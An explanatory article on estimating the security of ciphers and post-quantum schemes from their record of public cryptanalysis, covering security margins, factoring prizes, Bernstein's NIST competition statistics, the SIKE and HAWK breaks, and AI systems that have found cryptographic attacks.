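This is why a plateau after serious work is better evidence of security than an absence of papers. Suppose serious work would expose a flaw with probability 0.9. If papers show that the work took place, d is 0.9, and a design that started at even odds of being breakable now has a 9% probability of being breakable. If there are no papers and the chance that anyone did serious work is one half, d is 0.45 and the probability is 35%.

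Plotting only the number of steps can mislead. A 2013 attack on seven rounds of AES takes 2^99 steps, but it also needs 2^97 pieces of data and 2^100 units of memory. Another, from 2018, takes 2^146 steps but needs only 2^26 pieces of data, which an attacker could much more realistically collect.

### "Too Much Crypto" and the case for spare rounds

A cipher's security margin is the number of rounds it uses minus the number researchers can attack. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson argues that the margins of several standard designs are wastefully large. He proposes reducing AES-128 from 10 rounds to 9, ChaCha from 20 to 8, and the hash functions BLAKE2b from 12 to 8 and SHA-3 from 24 to 10. These changes would make ChaCha 2.5 times as fast, but AES-128 only 1.1 times as fast.

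Aumasson attributes the excess rounds to designers choosing a high number at the start, when nobody knows how good the attacks will be and a break would eliminate them from a competition. Nobody revisits the choice later. SHA-3 had 18 rounds when its designers submitted it, and they raised the number to 24 after someone described an attack on 18 rounds that required 2^1024 steps. As of November 2025, no practical attack had reached more than five rounds. Aumasson suspects that the people competent to argue for fewer rounds have nothing to gain by it.

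He does not claim to have proved that attacks won't improve, but he chose round counts for which he was confident that no one would ever find an attack even close to practical. In his 2025 review, he gave all four proposals a passing grade. A July 2026 revision of the paper, updated for new cryptanalysis, still calls the margins overly generous.

The ChaCha figures are less reassuring than that verdict suggests. When he first made the proposal, the work needed to attack seven rounds had fallen by a factor of 2^13 in eleven years, which looked like a plateau. Over the next six years it fell by a factor of 2^87, and the attack on six rounds dropped from 2^127 steps to 2^57. These attacks remain unusable, since the one on seven rounds requires about 2^126 blocks of data. No one has published an attack on eight rounds. But 8-round ChaCha has only one round more than the longest version attacked,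 compared with thirteen for the standard version, and Bernstein considers the shorter version too risky.

Aumasson observes that an existing technique usually improves in small steps, while large improvements come from new types of attack. This also supports the case for spare rounds, which protect against techniques that nobody has invented yet. A plateau is good evidence that the known techniques are exhausted, but much weaker evidence about new ones. Bernstein thinks designers undervalue spare rounds out of overconfidence, despite many past attacks that a larger margin would have stopped. He imagines a competition in which every cipher must have twice as many rounds as it seems to need, and expects that this would prevent most breaks, though not all. Schneier took a similar position in 2009, when he suggested 16 rounds for AES-128 after new attacks on AES-256.

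Aumasson also argued that an unexpected attack would do little harm. He imagined a 2^100 attack on AES-128 by someone with 10 billion processor cores, each testing 10 billion keys a second, who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of success. An early version of the paper said this would take more than twelve thousand years. The correct figure is about twelve thousand seconds, or about three and a half hours. A 2021 revision fixed a calculation error, presumably this one. Nobody owns such a machine, so the scenario is still far-fetched, but the corrected figure gives less reason to dismiss a 2^100 attack than the original did.

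Extra rounds do not protect AES against attacks that recover keys by measuring how long a computer takes to encrypt. They also slow a cipher, and a slow cipher may go unused. Android required phones to encrypt their storage from 2015 but exempted those on which AES ran too slowly. In 2019 Google brought encryption to these phones with a system built on 12-round ChaCha. This gave their owners a cipher with a smaller margin, where previously they had no encryption. Reducing the margin has little benefit when a device can run the full number of rounds fast enough, as most modern hardware can with AES.

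### What an unclaimed prize shows

In 2001, RSA Laboratories began offering prizes for factoring particular numbers, ranging from $10,000 for a 576-bit number to $200,000 for a 2,048-bit one. Teams won the 576-bit prize in 2003 and the $20,000 prize for 640 bits in 2005. The company ended the contest in 2007 with the larger prizes unclaimed. Researchers factored the 768-bit number in 2009, after the company had withdrawn its $50,000 prize, using the equivalent of almost 2,000 years of computing on one processor core.

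Money was evidently not the main reason for that work, so the unclaimed $200,000 is weak evidence about 2,048-bit numbers. Someone with a fast factoring method could have found more profitable uses for it. The range of sizes was more informative because it showed how far the known methods had advanced. The company Certicom set up a similar series for elliptic-curve cryptography in 1997, and volunteers solved its 109-bit problems in 2002 and 2004. Such a series tracks progress against public-key systems, roughly as attacks on shortened versions do for ciphers.

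Schneier criticized cracking contests in *Crypto-Gram* in 1998 because organizers often withhold information that a real attacker would have, and because nobody can tell how much competent work a contest attracted. He valued a good cryptanalyst's time at $125 an hour. At that rate, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks, which is not enough for a thorough analysis. The contestant may also find nothing or lose to somebody faster. Experts are better off taking paid work or attacking something that will get them a publication. If a little-known company's prize goes unclaimed for ten years, it is quite possible that no expert ever examined the system.

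Bitcoin avoids some of these problems. Owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so anyone who could calculate private keys from public ones could steal coins worth many billions of dollars, without needing a judge to award a prize. That this has not visibly happened is good evidence that no one who wants the money has a practical attack on that particular curve. It is much weaker evidence that no intelligence agency has one, since an agency might prefer to keep its method for other targets. A careful thief could also take a few coins at a time and let the victims assume that their keys had leaked. An attack needing 2^100 steps would be far faster than the roughly 2^128 steps the curve is meant to require, but still too slow to steal any coins.

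### Three records compared

In 1978, Robert McEliece published what is now one of the oldest public-key systems still unbroken in its general form. The public key describes an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to data so that a receiver can repair damage, but it hides the structure that makes the repair fast. The sender encodes the message and deliberately adds errors. The owner of the private key knows the hidden structure and can remove them. To everyone else the code looks random, and no fast method is known for correcting errors in a random code.

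Dozens of papers have improved the main attack, information-set decoding, which dates from 1962. McEliece chose his original key size so that an attack would take about 2^64 operations. In 2008 Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters reduced that to about 2^60 and ran the attack on a computer cluster. This technically broke the 1978 parameters, but larger keys restore the security, and for large keys decades of improvements have barely changed how the number of operations grows with key size. Not all variants of McEliece have held up as well. Harald Niederreiter proposed one in 1986 that used codes with more structure, and two Russian researchers broke it in 1992.

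The table compares McEliece's system with AES-128 and TEA3. TEA3 is slightly older than AES, and all three have gone many years without a practical break at the sizes people would use today.

| | McEliece | AES-128 | TEA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | 1978 | 1998 | mid-1990s |
| Full design public since | 1978 | 1998 | 2023 |
| Person-years of attack | unknown, substantial | unknown, probably the most of the three | unknown, very small |
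| Published attack work | dozens of papers | a large literature | a preliminary look and one in-depth study |
| Independent teams | many | many | two |
| Range of methods | mostly one family of attacks, plus attempts to uncover the hidden code | several families | a few, briefly |
| Reward for a break | modest at first, because huge keys discouraged use | very high | high for spies, modest for academics |
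| Visible failures | slow progress on one attack | attacks on 5, 6 and 7 rounds | an attack that needs three more bits of input |
| Related designs | several with more structure broken | techniques that worked on older ciphers tried | TEA1 deliberately weakened |

McEliece's system is the oldest, but AES has probably been studied the most. TEA3 is older than AES but ranks last on almost every measure of attention. Suppose an assessor gives AES a d of 0.95 and TEA3 a d of 0.3, which are plausible guesses. Starting from even odds, the probability of being breakable would be about 5% for AES and 41% for TEA3. Even odds are generous to TEA3, since the same standards body approved TEA1. With a prior of 80% that TEA3 is breakable, its figure rises to 74%.

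## What competitions show about candidates that survived

An assessor with only one design to examine must guess d. Competitions provide a better basis for estimating it, because dozens of designs become public on the same day and anyone can check years later how many were broken and when.

In 2023, Bernstein searched the literature for attacks on each of the 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its post-quantum competition. Most were encryption systems, and the rest were signature schemes.

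### The fate of 69 submissions

Each submission came with one or more parameter sets, which are choices of key length and similar numbers that trade speed against security. Bernstein looked only at the smallest set in each original submission. He counted the submission as broken if a published attack could defeat its claimed security property with less work than finding an AES-128 key, even if the submission was later repaired. He did not count software bugs as breaks, and he treated doubtful cases as unbroken. He stopped collecting attacks on 1 November 2023.

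NIST ended the first round in January 2019 by selecting 26 candidates for further study, some of them mergers of several submissions. Bernstein traced 24 of these back to 28 of the original 69 submissions. He left out the other two, Round5 and a new version of Picnic, because they were redesigned systems that avoided known breaks in their predecessors.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
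|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken and selected by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Few of these verdicts are close. For 20 of the 33 broken designs, someone had demonstrated the attack or it took practically no work. Estimates for most of the others run from 2^35 to 2^97 operations, far below the target. The exception is EMBLEM, where Bernstein put the attack at no more than 2^136 gates, against 2^143 for AES-128. He got the EMBLEM figure by scaling down a rough estimate for a different design, and he admits that a more careful calculation could reverse the verdict, which would leave 32 breaks.

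Bernstein is not a neutral observer, since he helped design several of the submissions, including Classic McEliece, NTRU Prime and SPHINCS+, and has used freedom-of-information proceedings to obtain NIST's internal documents about the competition. But he published his data and names the attack behind every verdict, so a skeptic can check each one. NIST's list of designs broken in the first round also matches his, except that it lacks EMBLEM, HILA5 and Picnic. He had little room to hunt for a striking result, because he used the complete pool of submissions and the selections that had actually taken place. He declined to study NIST's later rounds because they involved too few designs and had left attackers too little time.

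The 48% figure describes public-key designs, many based on mathematics that had not been studied for long and some by people with little experience, so it should not serve as a prior for every new cipher. Attacks on HK17, Lepton and McNie appeared before the end of 2017, within weeks of publication. The 25% figure is more useful to most assessors because it describes designs that had already survived about a year of open attack.

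### How much the first round missed

By the end of the first round, researchers had broken 21 of the 69 submissions. At least 33 were breakable, so they had broken at most 64% of the breakable designs (21 of 33). Averaged over the whole pool, d for about a year of competition was therefore at most 0.64.

With q = 33/69 and d = 21/33, the formula for an unbroken design gives

(12/69) / (48/69) = 25%

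This matches the table because both figures come from the same counts. The formula is more useful for seeing what happens if the counts are too low. If seven more of the survivors are breakable and nobody has noticed, then q is 58%, the first round exposed only 53% of the breakable designs, and 19 of its 48 survivors (40%) were breakable.

Of the 48 first-round survivors, 12 later failed, as did 10 of the 28 designs NIST selected. Bernstein compared these counts with a 10% failure rate, the highest that someone who trusts public review might have expected. If each design had a 10% chance of failing, 12 or more failures among 48 would happen about once in 450 tries, and 10 or more among 28 about once in 4,000.

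These calculations treat every break as a separate event, which Bernstein acknowledges is wrong. Four of the selected designs, LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, used closely related error-correcting codes, and attacks in one paper broke all four. Another attack broke both LEDAkem and LEDApkc. If each family counts as one design, 8 of 44 survivors failed, and a true failure rate of 10% would produce a result that bad about 7% of the time. Among the selected designs, 6 of 24 failed, which would happen about 3% of the time at the same rate. The evidence still suggests a failure rate above 10%, but much less strongly.

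The late breaks also became less frequent. Ten of the twelve came from papers in 2020 and 2021, and the other two, the breaks of Rainbow and SIKE, came in 2022. Bernstein found none in the first ten months of 2023. Attackers may have already found the easier flaws by then. Yet Rainbow and SIKE were among the most prominent candidates in the competition, so the designs that lasted longest before being broken were ones that people had studied.

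### Why the selected designs did worse

NIST described security as its most important criterion, but the designs it kept failed more often than those it dropped. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 of the 48 surviving designs would have less than a 1% chance of producing at least 10 failures among those chosen and at most 12 overall.

That test makes the result look more surprising than it is, and the difference between the groups could easily be luck. The calculation leaves out any outcome with more than 12 failures, even though 13 failures, all among the selected designs, would have been more embarrassing for NIST. A more common test fixes the total at 12 and calculates the chance that a random selection would include at least 10 of them, which is about 4%. Counting each of the two broken families as one design raises the chance to 19%. One paper broke both of the dropped designs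 that failed, BIG QUAKE and Round2, and also counting those two as one lowers it to 9%.

It could also have a cause, and Bernstein proposes two. NIST may have favored fast designs, and fast designs may be less secure. Some evidence supports this. NIST rejected three submissions as "too inefficient", two based on very large RSA keys and a signature scheme called DualModeMS, and all three remained unbroken at the cut-off. But SIKE was one of the slowest candidates, and NTS-KEM had enormous public keys, so a preference for speed does not seem to explain two of the ten selected failures. Settling the matter would require comparing the performance of all 48 survivors, which Bernstein did not do. NIST also never explained why it dropped the other 17 unbroken designs.

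Alternatively, NIST's selection may have drawn attackers to the selected designs and away from the rest. On this account the dropped designs are no safer, and their remaining flaws haven't been found because attackers were looking elsewhere. If the dropped designs were breakable as often as the selected ones, about 7 of the 20 would be breakable. Researchers had found only 2, so d would be about 0.28 for the dropped group, even if researchers had already found every flaw in the selected group. Bernstein gives a similar example in which attackers later break 6 more of the dropped designs and none of the selected ones. The failure rate among all survivors would be 37.5%, slightly worse than the selected group's 35.7%, and NIST's choices would look better than the chimpanzee's.

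The attacks on the dropped designs fit this account. Simple attacks in a single paper broke both BIG QUAKE and Round2, and none of the 20 fell to a long study of its particular mathematics. However, many dropped designs closely resemble selected ones, and an attack on one can apply to the other. When researchers published a new attack on a group of signature schemes, they calculated how much computation it would take against GeMSS, which NIST had selected, but it also applied to two similar schemes that NIST had dropped. Gravity-SPHINCS is likewise very similar to SPHINCS+, and QC-MDPC to BIKE. A serious attack on the selected design in either pair would probably have worked on the other too, so scrutiny of the selected designs also tested Gravity-SPHINCS and QC-MDPC after NIST dropped them. Their clean records are therefore stronger evidence than those of dropped designs with no selected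 relative.

NIST's wish for variety may also explain part of the difference. It said it wanted "to keep diversity, but reduce numbers", and it kept all four of the related code-based designs that the same attack later broke. None of the unbroken designs it dropped were of that type, so the attack could only affect the selected group.

The designs also vary so much that the averages are hard to apply to any one of them. Twelve of the 28 selected submissions rely on lattices, and none of these counts as broken, so all ten failures were among the other 16. The lattice designs may be better, but they also benefit from Bernstein's rule for doubtful cases, because published estimates of lattice attacks cover such a wide range that he could seldom call a design broken with confidence. Applying the group's average failure rate of 36% to a new design built on unfamiliar codes would probably be too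 optimistic.

### Too many designs for too few attackers

The AES competition had 15 candidates, and later competitions had many more. The SHA-3 competition had 51 in its first round, CAESAR had more than 50 authenticated ciphers (which conceal a message and also reveal tampering), and NIST's post-quantum competition had 69. The number of people able to break such designs did not grow to match. In Bernstein's list of attacks, 17 of the 33 designs were broken by Ward Beullens, Lorenz Panny, Jean-Pierre Tillich or Bernstein himself, working alone or with others. If two of them had spent those years on something else, several more designs might well have survived the first round without being any more secure.

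Experts from NESSIE, a European project that evaluated cryptographic designs, worried that the work on the five AES finalists was "very limited." NIST's second-round list in 2019 had five times as many candidates, and most of them relied on mathematics that cryptanalysts had studied far less than the techniques behind AES.

Organizers can openly direct researchers' attention to particular candidates. eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers that began in 2004, marked some of its candidates as "focus" designs and encouraged researchers to concentrate on them. This is a sensible use of experts' limited time, since a thorough analysis of a cipher that is about to be eliminated for other reasons has little value. But it makes the survivors harder to compare, because a design outside the focus group could also finish the phase without a successful attack after receiving much less analysis.

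The rules of a competition also affect which attacks people look for. All 69 designs were supposed to resist quantum computers, but none of the breaks Bernstein lists came from a quantum attack. He suggests that quantum attacks may matter only for kinds of design that nobody submitted, that they may be too difficult to have been found yet, or that NIST's rules may have discouraged people from looking for them.

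Bernstein gives some evidence for the effect of the rules. Trying every AES-128 key takes about 2^128 ordinary operations or about 2^64 quantum ones, and an attack that beats either number counts as a break. For almost every submission, the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary limit, so beating that limit was the easier way to get a result. Martin Albrecht and three colleagues found a faster ordinary method for one step in attacking lattices. They estimated that a quantum version would beat earlier quantum attacks on lattices of practical size, but noted that their work did not invalidate any claimed security level. A first detailed analysis of the quantum version appeared only in 2023, about three years later. If Bernstein is right about the incentive, d for quantum attacks could be much lower than d for ordinary ones, even though resistance to quantum attacks was the reason for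 the competition.

Bernstein proposes studying how cryptanalysts choose their targets and how the time spent on a design changes the chance of missing an attack. That would test the attention explanation directly, without waiting another decade for people to find flaws.

### Winners that fell

The few designs that win a competition usually receive more attention than those that leave early, but some winners have still failed soon after selection. In 2003 NESSIE, whose experts had complained about thin analysis of AES, recommended SFLASH, a signature scheme designed for cheap smart cards. Four years later, Vivien Dubois, Pierre-Alain Fouque, Adi Shamir and Jacques Stern published a practical way to forge its signatures.

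eSTREAM announced a portfolio of eight ciphers in April 2008. One of them, F-FCSR-H, updated its internal state in an unusual way that made it fast in hardware. Within months Martin Hell and Thomas Johansson had published a practical attack, and the organizers removed the cipher that September. It had been through about three years of public evaluation.

CAESAR has done better. None of the six ciphers it chose in 2019 has a well-known break. Bernstein, who helped organize the competition, can fairly count this in its favor, but six designs are too few to prove much. If a quarter of such winners were breakable and someone always published the break, a group of six would still have no published breaks 18% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, the record rules out only failure rates above 39%.

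Winners can also fail in ways that these counts leave out. During the AES competition, evaluators described the table lookups that many AES programs use as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". That was wrong, and Bernstein reports that the mistake still causes security problems. He says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition, and he doesn't conclude that competitions are a bad idea. His study can't settle that comparison, because all 69 submissions it covers came from a competition.

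### NIST's second competition for signatures

In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes, mainly because most of those it had already chosen depended on lattices. It received 50 submissions by June 2023 and accepted 40. It checked only that each submission was complete before accepting it, so acceptance was no evidence of security. In October 2024 it chose 14 candidates for a second round.

*Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST weighed the analysis. NIST considered the "overall quantity, quality, and maturity" of work on each candidate and on similar schemes. It also considered attacks that fell short of a break but cast doubt on a candidate's assumptions or seemed likely to improve. An assessor would estimate d and q in much the same way, though NIST attached no numbers to either. The report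 concentrates on why candidates advanced and does not count broken submissions, so nobody can use it to repeat Bernstein's comparison of selected and dropped designs.

A poor record did not always eliminate a candidate. SNOVA is one of several attempts to shrink the public keys of an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV). UOV hides a structure in a system of quadratic equations, and the signer uses that structure to solve them easily. In the first round, an attack affected some of SNOVA's parameter sets. Its designers changed the parameters, and then a different attack affected the new ones. Alagic and colleagues acknowledge that this history made them doubt SNOVA more than related schemes. They kept it because some parameter sets had survived both attacks, and those sets had the smallest public keys.

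The second round was worse for this family. According to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), the new wedge attack took three of UOV's four parameter sets below their security targets and broke most of SNOVA's. MAYO lost about 30 bits of security in one of its smaller sets. Within the family, only QR-UOV was unaffected, because it uses a different kind of number system. Outside the family, LESS lost between 12 and 24 bits, and an attack on CROSS forced its designers to change its parameters.

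In May 2026 Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) announced that nine candidates, including all four schemes from the UOV family, would go on to a third round. *NIST Narrows the Field* reports that NIST kept the four because no one had broken UOV's basic construction, new parameters seemed to restore security, and no other family offered such short signatures. NIST also indicated that it was unlikely to standardize any of the four without another round of evaluation.

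The extra round is important because earlier study of a design only partly applies once the design has been repaired. UOV's basic construction has been public since 1999, and more than 25 years of attacks on it count in its favor, but the new parameters have been studied for only months.

NIST dropped the candidate PERK, whose underlying problem is about 30 years old. Few people had published attacks on that problem, and NIST preferred FAEST, which was faster and whose security rests mainly on AES. NIST judged PERK's problem by the work done on it instead of its age. It was more lenient with SQIsign, whose mathematics is so specialized that relatively few cryptographers can fully analyze it. SQIsign's signatures are only 148 bytes, and NIST kept it and asked for more study.

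HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine, and it lasted less than three months. NIST had kept it in 2024 for its strong performance, while warning that its security arguments relied on problems less studied than those behind Falcon, an earlier scheme. The events leading to its break began that year, when Luo and colleagues found a symmetry, a way of mapping a lattice onto itself, that broke one of HAWK's two main assumptions. HAWK's designers reworded the assumption to allow for it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved that anyone who knew a symmetry of another, nontrivial kind could recover HAWK's keys, reducing its security to about half the claimed number of bits. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry from a public key, and they presented their work as a reason for confidence in the reworded assumption.

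Straznickas and Weis (2026), of Anthropic, found a way to compute such a symmetry and then used van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the key. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme in late July (The Hacker News, 2026). Like the partial attack on LANE, the 2025 paper was a reason to raise both d and q, because it showed that capable people were studying HAWK but also that a break needed only one more step. Counting the paper only as another failed attack would have raised confidence in HAWK when there was reason to lower it.

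Other researchers were working on HAWK at the same time. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) disproved a claim that the scheme had certain extra protections against people who register specially built public keys. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that would be far faster than Anthropic's, though it depends on four unproven assumptions about numbers. Mureau and Pellet-Mary posted a further analysis, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), at the end of July. This burst of work after NIST's announcement is only modest evidence that selection attracts attackers, because some of the research must have started earlier and HAWK's performance would have interested researchers anyway.

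Attacks have therefore weakened at least 6 of the 14 candidates (UOV, MAYO, SNOVA, LESS, CROSS and HAWK) since the start of the second round. That is 43% in less than two years. The figure is not directly comparable with the 25% or 36% from the earlier competition, because it includes any substantial loss of security, whereas Bernstein required a break of the smallest parameter set. The wedge attack also accounts for three of the six. Even so, treating the 14 survivors as nearly safe in 2024 would have been a mistake, and one of the nine that remained in May 2026 fell by the end of July.

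### Two candidates with the same clean record

Lists of surviving candidates usually call them all "unbroken", though experts may have very different levels of confidence in them. Bernstein (2021) imagined an expert who gives five unbroken algorithms chances of 90%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 60% of being secure. He called this "incredibly useful information" but did not expect to see it published, because people would blame the expert if the algorithm with a 60% chance were later broken. An expert who must justify a choice in public will list its merits and keep the percentage private. This makes it harder to address Bernstein's 2023 complaint that NIST did not explain how much weight it gave each feature of the submissions.

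An assessor without access to such private opinions can still separate candidates by the attention they have received. Suppose designs A and B have survived a competition like NIST's, and each had a 48% chance of being breakable at the start. Several independent teams have attacked A with a range of methods and published partial results, so the assessor sets d at 0.9 for A. Few people understand B's mathematics, and its designers wrote most of the papers about it, so the assessor sets d at 0.3 for B.

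| Candidate | d | Breakable, if the prior was 48% | Breakable, if the prior was 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8% | 13% |
| B | 0.3 | 39% | 51% |

The right-hand column uses a higher prior to allow for undiscovered flaws in the earlier submissions, since 48% is only a lower limit on the share that were breakable. This makes both candidates look worse, but the difference between them remains large.

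B may still be the better design. The assessor's figures reflect the available evidence, and B's evidence is thin mainly because few people have looked for flaws. B's figure would fall to A's 8% only if further scrutiny found nothing despite having about an 86% chance of finding any flaw that the earlier work had missed. That would take a lot of work. The first round of NIST's competition, with its 69 designs and overlapping attackers, had at most a 64% chance of exposing a breakable design, even though the easy flaws had not yet been found.

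## How a long unbroken record can mislead

When NIST ended the first round of its competition, the surviving designs had been open to attack for about a year. A record of ten or twenty years usually deserves far more trust, but some well-known designs failed after a decade or more without a public break.

### A missing idea

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo published SIDH, a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. The NIST candidate SIKE builds on it. Bernstein recounts that Cloudflare and Google tested SIKE in a large-scale experiment, and that an advocate advertised it as "a decade unscathed". On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round. Less than four weeks later, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) presented a program that recovered a key of SIKE's smallest proposed size in 62 minutes on one processor core. Microsoft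 had offered $50,000 for solving an even smaller instance, and *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reported that the program solved it in under five minutes.

Mathematicians can add points on an elliptic curve much as they add numbers, and an isogeny is a map between two such curves that preserves this addition. In SIDH, Bob applies a secret isogeny to a public curve and publishes the resulting curve. An attacker could try to find the isogeny from the two curves, but the best general methods need about p^(1/4) steps, where p is a prime number. In the smallest version, p has 434 bits, so this takes about 2^108 steps. Alice does the same as Bob with her own secret isogeny. To agree on a shared key, each must also publish where their isogeny sends two particular points, and the attack depends on these extra points.

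Two elliptic curves together form a two-dimensional object. Maps lead from it to other two-dimensional objects, nearly all of which don't split into two curves. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 describes the exceptional cases in which a chain of such maps ends at another pair of curves. Castryck and Decru guess the first digit or two of Bob's secret and use his published points to build a chain. The chain ends at a pair if the guess is right and almost never does if it is wrong, so the attacker can confirm a few digits and move on to the next. In the smallest version, the secret has 137 digits in base 3. Guessing them two at a time takes about 300 attempts, compared with up to 3^137, or about 2^217, for guessing them all at once.

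Kani's theorem was 14 years old when SIDH appeared, and for another 11 years nobody published the connection. Then a second team, Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale, reached related ideas at almost the same time as the first. General methods had failed for years, which was evidence that isogenies are hard to find, and Bernstein notes that the new attacks do not seem to apply to an older isogeny system. But SIDH relied on a different problem, in which the attacker also sees the extra points.

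Two earlier attacks were warnings about the extra points that SIDH publishes. Castryck and Decru (2023) listed both in a talk on their own attack. Steven Galbraith and three colleagues had used the points to extract an SIDH key that its owner used repeatedly, and a team of seven had used them to attack versions in which Alice's and Bob's secrets differ greatly in size. Neither attack worked on SIKE, which protected reused keys and used secrets of similar size, so its record remained unbroken. An assessor could still have noticed that attacks using the extra points were making progress while the general methods had stalled.

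Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, failed in a similar way. It adds layers to the older UOV scheme for efficiency. In 2022 Ward Beullens recovered a signing key for Rainbow's smallest proposed size in about 53 hours on a laptop. The attack did not break UOV's basic construction. Beullens had already published faster attacks on Rainbow in 2020, so this failure surprised people less than SIKE's. In both cases the flaw lay in structure that the designers had added to an older problem, and researchers studying the older problem had barely tested that addition.

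### An attack that nobody publishes

The hash function MD5 appeared in 1992 with a conjecture that finding a collision would take 2^64 operations. Cryptanalysts soon warned about it, and Bernstein quotes a paper whose authors expected their techniques to produce MD5 collisions. The public break came 12 years after MD5's publication. Researchers later used collisions to forge certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity, for any site they chose.

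The Flame malware, whose makers had their own variant of this attack, shows that outsiders can underestimate what a secret group can do. The analysis that Bernstein cites concluded that designing the variant "required world-class cryptanalysis". But Flame is limited evidence about unbroken records, because nothing in the case shows that its makers could produce collisions before the public break. They may have been ahead only in forging certificates. The break was already public when Flame exploited systems that still accepted MD5.

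DES is a clearer example of an attack method staying secret. Its designers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis early on, but one of them, Don Coppersmith, acknowledged this only after outsiders had published the method and found that it did less damage to DES than to many slightly altered versions. Until 1990, a cipher from anyone outside that group could have had a clean public record and still been weak against an attack that IBM already knew. The visible signs of the secret were that IBM had not fully explained how it chose DES's internal tables and that small changes to the cipher made it much weaker.

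According to Bernstein, this story encouraged a belief that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had strengthened DES. An internal NSA history, which the agency released in stages after 2006, is less flattering. NSA officials discussed whether a standard could resist everything except massive brute force yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". The agency helped IBM strengthen the tables, but it also tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. The short key was at least public, and critics objected to it before DES became a standard.

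Well-intentioned researchers keep attacks secret too, though usually for weeks. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. For at least four weeks, HAWK had a clean public record while a small group knew how to weaken it. In November, rumors spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects communications. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026), they centered on RSA, the public-key system based on factoring. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the fears were unfounded. An unpublished result did exist, but it concerned lattices and was far from practical. Nobody could have told from the literature published by that month which account was true.

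### An attack outside the definition

During the AES competition, evaluators wrongly ruled out timing attacks on the table lookups in many AES programs. The position of each lookup depends on the secret key. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a lookup takes less time if that part of the table is already there. An attacker who times enough encryptions can work out which positions the program used, and from them the key.

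The evaluators knew about timing attacks in general but wrongly assumed that a lookup always takes the same time. Anyone with the right hardware could have checked this by measuring it. The mathematical work on AES could not have corrected the mistake, because it dealt with the cipher's inputs and outputs and not with how long a computer takes, so its d for timing attacks was zero.

AES remains unbroken by the definition used here, because the cipher's security claims don't cover timing. But a user whose key leaks through timing is still harmed. A buyer of an encryption product should therefore consider the cipher's record separately from the software's, which begins only when the program is written.

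*Risks of Relying on Cryptography*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how suddenly attacks that use more than messages and ciphertexts can spread. The open research community had not considered such attacks before the first one appeared. Afterwards, researchers used a device's power consumption, its radiation and errors they deliberately caused in it. One researcher exploited the way a common message format was used to read RSA-protected messages without factoring anything. An NSA employee once looked at the author as if he came from another planet when he complained that a particular attack was cheating.

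### No known losses

Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, said in 2002 that "Cryptography is usually bypassed" and that he knew of no major system that hackers had broken into through cryptanalysis. In 2011 Ian Grigg and Peter Gutmann wrote that in the previous 15 years "no one ever lost money to an attack on a properly designed cryptosystem", excluding amateur designs and very short keys. These remarks extend the unbroken record beyond academic research to attacks by criminals, who have better reasons than academics to look for breaks.

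Bernstein replied in a 2013 talk by asking what the claim means. Perhaps real-world cryptography is infeasible to break, perhaps attackers could break it but have easier options, or perhaps the claim is false and people are breaking it now. Grigg chose the second meaning in a post on his blog Financial Cryptography, *Dan Bernstein rises to the Shamir-Grigg-Gutmann challenge* (2013). He argued that businesses compare risks by the money they lose, and that "Unreported losses don't exist" for that purpose.

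That is a defensible way to set a budget, since an organization that spends on protection against factoring before it has fixed its passwords is wasting money. Aumasson notes that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 2^100 operations, while an attacker who takes over a company that issues website certificates needs almost none.

But if thieves always take the easier route, they are not testing the cipher, so their failure to break it adds nothing to d. They may start testing it once someone closes the easier routes. Grigg's rule about unreported losses also amounts to assuming that every successful attack becomes public, though he acknowledges that someone has probably lost money without reporting it. He also sets espionage aside, although spies are among the people most likely to have a secret attack and least likely to cause a loss that shows up in the accounts. Flame, which came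 to light a year after Grigg and Gutmann's remark, depended on cryptanalysis but caused no reported financial loss.

After a break, defenders of the claim can also always say that the algorithm was not "properly designed", but MD5 would have passed as properly designed for most of the 1990s.

### AI systems as attackers

By December 2026 AI systems had found attacks that specialists had missed for years, but no published AI result had broken a widely used cipher at full strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the best-documented work. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview developed the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattices and mostly helped with organization. At the $125 an hour that Schneier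 quoted for a good cryptanalyst in 1998, $100,000 would have paid for 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of one person's work.

The Chinese AI company MiniMax reported in November 2026 that an internal model had broken several old NIST candidates, including the hash function Blender. The table compares some of these claims with the best earlier results.

| Target | Public since | Best earlier attack | Attack found by AI |
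|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 7 of 10 rounds | 1998 | impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| Serpent, 6 of 32 rounds | 1998 | over 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions | practical, according to Anthropic |
| Blender-256, full | 2008 | no full collision, according to MiniMax | collision in under 3 seconds |
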